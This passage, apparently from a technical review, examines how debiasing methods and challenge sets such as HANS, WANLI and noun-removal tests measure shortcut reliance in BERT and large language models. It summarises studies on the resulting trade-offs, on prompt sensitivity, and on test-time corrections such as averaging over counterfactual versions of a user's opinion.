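Product of experts gained 33 points on the non-entailed HANS items but lost 27 on the entailed ones. Training on forgettable items raised the HANS score more than product of experts did, but product of experts raised the WANLI score far more. The WANLI score combines both labels, so some of that gain may come from answering "not entailed" more often.

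Rajaee and colleagues also found a bias that HANS cannot detect. They sorted SNLI items by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, and tested the ordinary BERT model on each group:

| Shared words | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Some, but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
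| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

BERT strongly favours entailment only when the word overlap is complete. When the sentences share few words, it favours non-entailment, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse word-overlap bias. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", although they have no words in common. The ordinary model already had this bias, and none of the debiasing methods Rajaee and colleagues tested reduced it much. HANS cannot test for the reverse bias, because every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise.

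The gap between the labels probably overstates the bias, because recognising an entailment without shared words requires more knowledge of word meanings. Rajaee and colleagues also note that some SNLI items of the rarer kinds are noisy.

To test whether the HANS gain from forgettable items depended on counterexamples to the overlap rule, they also removed the 782 non-entailed items with complete overlap and retrained the model. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items fell from 55.9% to 50.3%, still 21 points above ordinary training. Most of the gain therefore came from items that do not resemble HANS, but the experiment does not show what the model learned from them.

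### Moving to another shortcut

Nobody knows all the shortcuts in a real dataset, so it is hard to see what a model relies on after debiasing. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) therefore built six datasets with two shortcuts each. They debiased BERT against one shortcut and left the other available.

One task was to tell synonyms from antonyms in pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". To create the targeted shortcut, the researchers replaced "hate" with "like" in some entailed pairs and with "love" in some non-entailed pairs. To create the hidden shortcut, they began both sentences with "What we think" or "What we believe", using the same phrase for both sentences in entailed pairs and different phrases in non-entailed pairs.

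They then measured how often the model's answer matched the label that a shortcut pointed to. With two labels and independent features, a model that ignores the shortcut should match it about 50% of the time. Reweighting and product of experts lowered the match with the targeted shortcut from between 85% and 99% to about 50%. These are the results for the hidden shortcut:

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
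|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two sequences | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Compare the sums of their first five numbers | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| Check whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Statements with "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% |

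In experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, reweighting and product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden shortcut, but confidence regularization did so on only three of the six tasks. The paper's claim that debiasing consistently increased this reliance is therefore too broad. The methods removed the targeted shortcut, but on test items with neither shortcut, accuracy rose in only four of the 18 comparisons with ordinary training, by at most 2.5 points.

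Removing the hidden shortcut from the data did not solve this. With only the targeted shortcut present, reweighting raised accuracy on the first number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, but on the divisibility and pronoun tasks every method stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. BERT apparently could not learn these two tasks from only 5,000 and 2,080 training items, respectively, so a larger dataset might have given a different result.

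As in Alavi's linear model, removing one shortcut can also let a remaining shortcut determine more answers, simply because the removed one no longer adds to the real evidence against it. A challenge set aimed at the removed shortcut can miss this change, because a model that has moved to another shortcut will score higher on the set if that shortcut usually gives the right answer there. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers typically evaluate these methods on data without the targeted shortcut.

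### Side effects in ordinary NLI data

In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for such side effects in BERT models trained on MNLI. They used product of experts to counter one shortcut at a time and tested each model on several challenge sets. The scores are percentages, each the median of three runs.

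| Test items | Ordinary training | Against word overlap | Against hypothesis-only cues | Against sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| Hard SNLI items | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| MNLI items with misleading surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Items whose words suggest the wrong label | 65.4 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| Antonyms and other word replacements | 85.6 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
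| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Length stress test | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary MNLI items | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 |

Debiasing against word overlap raised the score on HANS by 7.2 points but lowered scores on five of the other six challenge sets by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Debiasing against length raised the score on the length test by half a point and lowered the score on HANS by 4.3. The smaller differences could be noise, but there is little sign of a general improvement.

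Combining the methods worked better with a separate model for each. Multiplying the item weights for all three shortcuts lowered the HANS score to 54.6%. An ensemble of three models, each trained with reweighting against a different shortcut, scored 72.5% on HANS and matched or beat ordinary training on every other set in the table except one, where it scored half a point lower. Some of this advantage may come from using three models instead of one.

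### Do scores on different sets move together during training?

If two test sets measure the same kind of generalisation, a model that does unusually well on one should also do unusually well on the other. Raw scores are a poor test of this, because both tend to rise as the model learns the task. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed that common cause in four steps:

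1. Save checkpoints t during fine-tuning, and measure ordinary accuracy sₜ and accuracy sₜᵈ on each out-of-distribution set d.
2. For each set, fit a curve fᵈ that predicts its score from ordinary accuracy.
3. Calculate the residual at each checkpoint, eₜᵈ = sₜᵈ − fᵈ(sₜ).
4. Correlate the residuals of each pair of sets across the checkpoints.

Suppose the curves predict 60% on HANS and 55% on PAWS for a checkpoint that actually scores 65% and 52%. The residuals are +5 and −3 points. If checkpoints that score above the prediction on HANS usually score below it on PAWS, the correlation between the residuals is negative, even if both scores rise over the whole run.

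They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT, with up to 30 billion parameters, and three sizes of OLMo 2, with up to 32 billion. They trained each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. The test sets were HANS, ANLI, PAWS, three ordinary entailment datasets (SciTail, RTE and WNLI), and whichever of MNLI and SNLI was not used for training. They removed neutral items, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

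The correlations between test sets showed no stable pattern. The same pair could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI instead of MNLI made no substantial difference.

One test set is also not enough to compare the models' final scores, because their ranking changes between sets. After training on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI and the largest OLMo 2 model scored 84.1%. OLMo 2 did better on PAWS (69.6% versus 49.7%), but OPT did better on SciTail (76.8% versus 60.7%).

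Some of the inconsistency may be noise. OPT stayed close to 50% on PAWS, ANLI and WNLI at every size, and when a model is guessing, small changes in its score are weak evidence about generalisation. Boglioni and colleagues also did not use debiasing methods. Their results are good evidence against assuming that a gain on one set will carry over to others, but they do not rule out that some challenge sets share a common cause.

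### Do other datasets detect known shortcuts?

Researchers often test a debiased model on another dataset for the same task, expecting the shortcut to fail there. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) checked this for question answering by splitting SQuAD's validation questions into two groups for each of seven suspected shortcuts. For example, to test whether models choose answers close to words from the question, they separated questions whose answers are near such words from the rest. They measured a model's reliance on each shortcut as the gap in accuracy between the two groups, after allowing for sampling error.

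A model's scores on other datasets can improve without the model relying less on the shortcut. Applying confidence regularization to BERT against the distance shortcut raised average F1 on three other datasets by 2.8 points, but reliance on that shortcut grew by 1.1 points. Learned-mixin reduced reliance the most on average, yet it lowered F1 on the other datasets by 5.3 points. Even where a method worked best against its target shortcut, reliance on the other shortcuts tended to grow, by an average of 0.3 to 0.6 points depending on the method.

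Mikula and colleagues suggest that datasets share shortcuts because their collection methods are similar or their annotators have similar backgrounds. If question writers in two projects both reuse words that appear next to the answer, the distance shortcut works in both datasets. A model that relies on it will then do well on the supposedly independent test.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested whether such datasets at least rank models correctly. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, including some of the most downloaded ones, and ranked them by accuracy on each of five other datasets. They also ranked them by how much accuracy they lost on SQuAD questions where each of five shortcuts does not apply. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings:

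τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

To see whether the datasets contain the same shortcuts, they also trained a large RoBERTa model on each one and measured how much it relied on the shortcuts in SQuAD.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average loss of accuracy after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
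| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD's own validation set | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Accuracy on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matched the ranking of models by shortcut reliance less closely than accuracy on SQuAD's ordinary validation set did. NaturalQuestions accuracy ordered about 55% of model pairs the same way as the shortcut ranking (τ = 0.09), barely above the 50% expected by chance. T5-Large, which scored highest on NaturalQuestions, lost an average of 4.7% of its accuracy where shortcuts did not apply, compared with 3.6% for the model least reliant on shortcuts.

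With only ten models, the differences among the top four datasets are too small to matter. Reordering two or three of the 45 pairs of models is enough to raise the agreement from 0.70 to 0.81. The better datasets also detect some shortcuts much better than others. TriviaQA's ranking of the models agrees well with their reliance on the distance shortcut (0.78), but its agreement with their reliance on any of the other four shortcuts is at most 0.42.

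Shared shortcuts alone do not explain why some datasets are poor tests. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA both relied heavily on SQuAD's shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best test and SearchQA one of the worst. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those in NaturalQuestions contain references, so scores on these two datasets may mostly reflect how well a model handles such formatting.

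### Choosing a group of test sets

These studies support choosing test sets by the errors they can reveal, since adding more datasets does not help if they all reward the same shortcut. For a method aimed at word overlap in NLI, a suitable group would include:

- HANS, with separate scores for entailed and non-entailed items, to detect overcorrection
- entailed items with few shared words, to detect the reverse bias
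- sets aimed at other known shortcuts in the training data, such as hypothesis-only cues and length
- items on which several shortcuts fail at once, where Alavi's theory predicts the lowest accuracy
- a dataset from another source, collected in a different way

Before using a dataset to test whether a model has stopped relying on a shortcut, a researcher can check how often the shortcut gives the right answer on that dataset. If the shortcut works as well there as in the training data, the dataset cannot show that the model has stopped using it. A set on which every model scores close to chance is also of little use for comparing models.

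Scores on different challenge sets should be reported separately. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends testing on several types and degrees of distribution shift, and reporting each result instead of one overall figure. Averaging HANS and WANLI scores would hide that different methods do better on each.

Defenders of single targeted sets can reply that these sets are meant to diagnose a specific fault, not to rank models by general robustness. McCoy and colleagues, for example, built HANS to test whether models use three particular heuristics. A developer who wants to know whether a model misreads passives would learn less from an average over eight datasets, which might barely change if the fault disappeared. One well-chosen dataset can also be as informative as many. TriviaQA alone agreed with the shortcut ranking about as well as the average of all five datasets did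 (0.81 against 0.76).

This reply is convincing for claims about the named fault, but a paper that presents a HANS gain as better language understanding still needs results on the other sets. Even the narrower claim that a model has stopped using word overlap as a shortcut needs results on the entailed HANS items, because a model that has learned to reject high-overlap hypotheses is still using overlap as a shortcut.

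## What do challenge sets measure in large language models?

Challenge sets can still expose shortcuts in large language models, but the scores are harder to interpret than those of fine-tuned models such as BERT. Researchers usually test a large model by giving it a prompt that contains an instruction and a test item, and the score depends on the wording of the prompt. They also rarely know what text the model was trained on, and that text may have included the test items.

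For a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, the MNLI test set is in-distribution and HANS is out-of-distribution. This distinction doesn't apply to a prompted model, because its pretraining text may include both datasets or neither. A gap between its MNLI and HANS scores shows that some items are harder for it, but not that those items are outside its training distribution. Any shortcut it follows may come from pretraining, instruction tuning or examples in the prompt.

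### Better scores on HANS, but the same kind of error

Large models do much better on HANS than BERT did. Min, Yang and Wein's *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS when prompted without examples. BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI for the same study scored 84% and 52%.

Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The graphs made small differences between similar sentences more prominent, so GPT-4o rejected entailment more often, which helps on HANS but hurts on MNLI. Changing the prompt can therefore produce the same trade-off as a debiasing method, without any training.

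Large language models still score much higher on the entailed half of HANS than on the non-entailed half, but the gap is smaller than it was for BERT in 2019. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two models on a small part of MNLI. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on MNLI, 99.9% on the entailed HANS items and 39.2% on the non-entailed ones. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8%, 99.2% and 45.1% on the same three measures. BERT had averaged 97% on the entailed items and 12% on the non-entailed ones.

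### Accuracy without the nouns

Another kind of test removes information that a person would need to answer. If a model still answers correctly, it must be using other cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied this test to eight large language models and several fine-tuned models in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026). They deleted all words of one class from both sentences in each pair, or shuffled the words. Without its nouns, for example, "The judge was paid by the actor" becomes "The was paid by the".

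They measure the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c).

Here s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert is the score on altered items, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. Removing the nouns lowered a fine-tuned RoBERTa model's MNLI accuracy from 87.8% to 72.8%. MNLI has three labels, so c is 33.3% and R = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72.

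The table gives accuracy on intact items and R after noun removal, both in percent. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, retained | ANLI, intact | ANLI, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
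| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The models that answer directly retain 36% to 72% on MNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. OLMo 3 7B and 32B retain almost the same share on MNLI, so size makes little difference. Shuffling the words gives a similar contrast, with the four open models (the two OLMo 3 models, Qwen and Muse Glimmer) retaining 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 18% on ANLI.

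Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the contrast to the datasets because such different models show it. MNLI has more cues that remain when the nouns are removed. But ANLI items also seem to depend more on particular facts. When only the numbers were removed, the open models kept 96% to 98% of their performance on MNLI, but 65% to 71% on ANLI. Nouns also carry many such facts, so artifacts may not explain the whole difference.

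Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model, retains nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. According to the paper, every other system retains at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral Large 3 retains only about one and a half times as much. Grok's scores also come from 400 items per task, so they are weak evidence that reasoning models behave differently.

### Correcting for a favourite answer

A prompted model may give the same answer nearly every time when the input no longer makes sense. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer on 87% of MNLI items when their nouns were removed, compared with 52% of intact items. Its raw answers retained only 22% of its above-chance performance.

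Some of that loss comes from the model's preference for one answer rather than from missing information. To correct for this preference, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the log probability the model gives each answer word, subtract that word's average log probability over all items altered in the same way, and choose the word with the highest result. The correction does not use the correct labels.

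Suppose a model strongly prefers "neutral" on noun-free items:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all items | −3.0 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Score on one item | −1.0 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Recentred score | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The raw answer is "neutral", but the model gives "entailment" a much higher probability than usual for this item, so the recentred answer is "entailment". With this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained 49% instead of 22%.

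Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not provide answer scores, so their figures in the table are uncorrected and may be too low. Recentring would be misleading on HANS because it would remove part of the preference for "entailment" that HANS is meant to detect.

### Have the models memorised the test?

MNLI has been public since 2017, so a model might recognise an item even with words missing. In one of several tests for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. The model succeeded on 56% of MNLI items, but often by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model succeeded on 29% of MNLI items and 27% to 34% of items in the three ANLI rounds.

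OLMo's pretraining text is public, so the researchers could also search it for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found premises from 21% of MNLI items and from 71% to 72% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, which use Wikipedia passages, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses in either dataset. The pretraining text therefore contained more of ANLI's source text, yet OLMo retained less of its performance on ANLI, the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation.

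They also compared items whose premises appear in that data with the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons across the open models showed a reliable difference, where chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions. The search was incomplete because it covered the data for OLMo 2 rather than OLMo 3 and would miss reworded copies of a benchmark.

If the shortcut explanation is right instead, removing nouns should reduce accuracy less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve, because their cues remain. On MNLI, this happened with Qwen3.8-27B and both OLMo 3 models. For OLMo 3 32B, these items lost 7.5 points less than the others. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words such as "not" and "never", the same items lost more than the others in all three models. But with GPT-4o, these items lost more than the others even when only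 nouns were removed, and most of the other models showed no reliable difference. The MNLI results alone therefore support the shortcut explanation for only some models.

### New items that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. Most of the premises came from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels matched. This left 168 MNLI-style items and 148 cue-free ones, plus 52 pairs made from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

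The table gives accuracy on intact cue-free items and the share of performance retained on both kinds of item, in percent.

| Model | Cue-free, intact | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
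| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs remained, the seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items. Memorisation cannot explain either result, because the items are new. The reversal fits the shortcut explanation well, since MNLI's strongest cues are function words such as "no" and "not". Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, also retained more on the MNLI-style items when nouns were removed, so reasoning did not stop it from benefiting from the cues.

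Every model nevertheless scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items. A model can therefore use cues when they are available and still draw the right inference without them. Removing the nouns left the models with little information besides the cues, so the experiment does not show how much they rely on cues in a complete sentence. HANS is more informative about this because it leaves the sentences intact.

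The new items have weaknesses. Most have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The agreement among eight models is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they all answered the same few hundred items, and the noun-removal gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 4 points. High accuracy on these fairly easy items does not show that the models can handle difficult inferences.

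Models can also do well on damaged items because they already know the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and five models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on yes/no questions. A classifier that read only the questions did no better than always giving the most frequent answer, so the models most likely relied on biomedical knowledge. Researchers therefore need further tests before they attribute a high score on damaged input to shortcuts.

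### How much does the prompt matter?

GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI in the experiment by Min and colleagues but 81.5% in the one by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. The two groups used different prompts and different samples of MNLI. Each used a single prompt for the task, so their results don't show how much of the gap is due to prompt wording.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how wording affects models' scores on widely used tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They altered questions without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks. These changes lowered a model's average score by up to about 21%. Under the most harmful change in each category, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 3% on average and GPT-5 lost about 5%. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

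Romanou and colleagues also separate two sources of variation. Let Y be 1 if the model answers an item correctly under a given version of the prompt, and 0 otherwise. Then

Var(Y) = Var(average result for each item) + average(variance within each item).

The first term is large when some items are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when rewording an item changes whether the model answers it correctly. If a model answers one question correctly under all four versions of a prompt and another under only two, the total variance is 0.1875, and two thirds of it (0.125) comes from changes within items.

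Variation within items made up about half of the total in most of the open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits on the effect of wording, because each model answered each version only once and some answers may vary by chance. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from three of the most harmful word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

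Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score the answers. A strict scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that results vary much less across paraphrased prompts when another language model judges whether each answer is correct. With this method, the standard deviation across prompts was below 2 points for two older models.

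Challenge sets are still useful for prompted models. A gap of 60 points between the two halves of HANS is far larger than most effects of prompt wording. But a difference of two or three points between models under one prompt is weak evidence that either is more robust. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several prompts and reporting the spread of scores, as they do with random seeds for fine-tuned models.

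### Does the trade-off persist when large models are fine-tuned?

Training against shortcuts can still greatly reduce a large model's ordinary accuracy. The clearest example is in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 photographs with features that had misled GPT-4o. An umbrella on a sunny day, for instance, might lead a model to answer that it is raining. For each photograph, they also generated ten images with the same misleading feature.

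They fine-tuned two models on different kinds of items and tested them on types of misleading features absent from training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading photographs | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary items | Qwen 2.5 7B, misleading photographs | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary items | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
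| Misleading photographs | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Misleading generated images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary items | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on misleading photographs but lowered ordinary accuracy by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Fine-tuning on ordinary items lowered ordinary accuracy by only one or two points, so further training alone does not explain the larger drops.

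Yang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on shortcuts for some of their performance on ordinary items. The training data may also have taught them to overcorrect. Every generated image contains a feature that suggests a wrong answer, so a model can do well by avoiding whatever answer the most prominent feature suggests. That rule fails on ordinary images, where the most prominent feature usually suggests the right answer. Adding ordinary items to the training data recovered about half of the lost performance, which fits this explanation.

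Qwen, however, gained 10 points from training on the misleading photographs and lost nothing on ordinary items, though each test used only about 25 misleading photographs. Warning the models in the prompt about misleading features also helped. GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading photographs rose from 16% to 42%, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 2 points. Llama and Qwen each gained about 14 points with no meaningful loss in ordinary accuracy.

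For language, Gao and colleagues obtained smaller gains at almost no cost. Their method adds two hints to the training process, one describing how to approach the task and one describing a misleading rule. It minimises

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₊ and L₋ are the losses when the prompt includes the good hint and the misleading one, and λ and γ are weights. The minus sign discourages the model from learning to reach the right answer by the misleading rule. The hints are absent at test time.

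Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. MNLI accuracy fell by 0.5 points for Llama and rose by 0.1 for Qwen. The HANS results don't include the spread between runs, so the size of these gains is uncertain. By comparison, product of experts with shortcuts found by *UNMASK* raised BERT's overall HANS score by 11 points and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.6% to 83.7%.

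In a medical task, Gao and colleagues gave Llama descriptions of patients along with a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in 70% of the training items that included one but wrong in the test. The method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2% with the misleading suggestion and from 65.8% to 68.2% without one.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, also report gains on both ordinary and out-of-distribution tests, but their results depend on the task. They used GPT-4o-mini to replace each event in a question, such as "husbands set the alarm", with a random letter. This hides familiar associations between events but keeps the logical structure. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the altered questions and altered the test questions in the same way.

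The table shows accuracy, in percent, when training included the reasoning steps. CLadder tests causal inference and PrOntoQA tests logical deduction. Their out-of-distribution versions contain events that contradict common sense.

| Training | CLadder, ordinary | CLadder, OOD | PrOntoQA, ordinary | PrOntoQA, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, original wording | 68.0 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 70.8 |
| 100 items, letters for events | 76.0 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 82.5 |
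| 90% of the data, original wording | 95.4 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 74.0 |
| 90% of the data, letters for events | 93.1 | 94.6 | 99.5 | 93.0 |

With 100 training items, the method improved both CLadder scores, but on PrOntoQA it gained 12 points out of distribution and lost 12 on the ordinary test. The paper's claim that ordinary accuracy never falls by more than 3% is therefore wrong. With most of the training data, the PrOntoQA loss almost disappeared and the out-of-distribution gain grew to 19 points. The loss with 100 items probably occurred because common sense gives the right answer on ordinary PrOntoQA items, and a model that cannot use it needs more than 100 items to learn the logic.

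It is also possible to remove a known shortcut without retraining. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each test item so that the shortcut takes every possible value, and average the model's predictions:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(τ(x, s)).

Here τ(x, s) is item x edited so that the shortcut has value s, M is the model's predicted probability, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. One of their tasks is to judge whether a mathematical solution is correct when the user has added an opinion about it. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 if the user calls the solution correct, 0.2 if the user calls it incorrect and 0.6 if the user is unsure. With equal weights, the weighted average is 0.57 whichever opinion the user gave.

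Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data where the user's opinion strongly predicted the label, then reversed that relation in the test. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. In one training setup, a version of the method that chooses the weights automatically raised the average from 0.06 to 0.73, while models trained on balanced data scored 0.69. Even without fine-tuning, the six models mostly followed the user's opinion and scored 0.11, which the method raised to 0.61.

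These results all come from the reversed test, but the theory behind the method implies that the correction would reduce performance on ordinary data. A predictor that ignores the opinion should rank solutions equally well however opinions relate to labels, so its ordinary AUROC should also be about 0.7. Following the opinion alone would give 0.95 on data like the training set, where the opinion matches the correct label 95% of the time. Unlike retraining, the correction leaves the original model unchanged, so a user can apply it only where the shortcut is unreliable.
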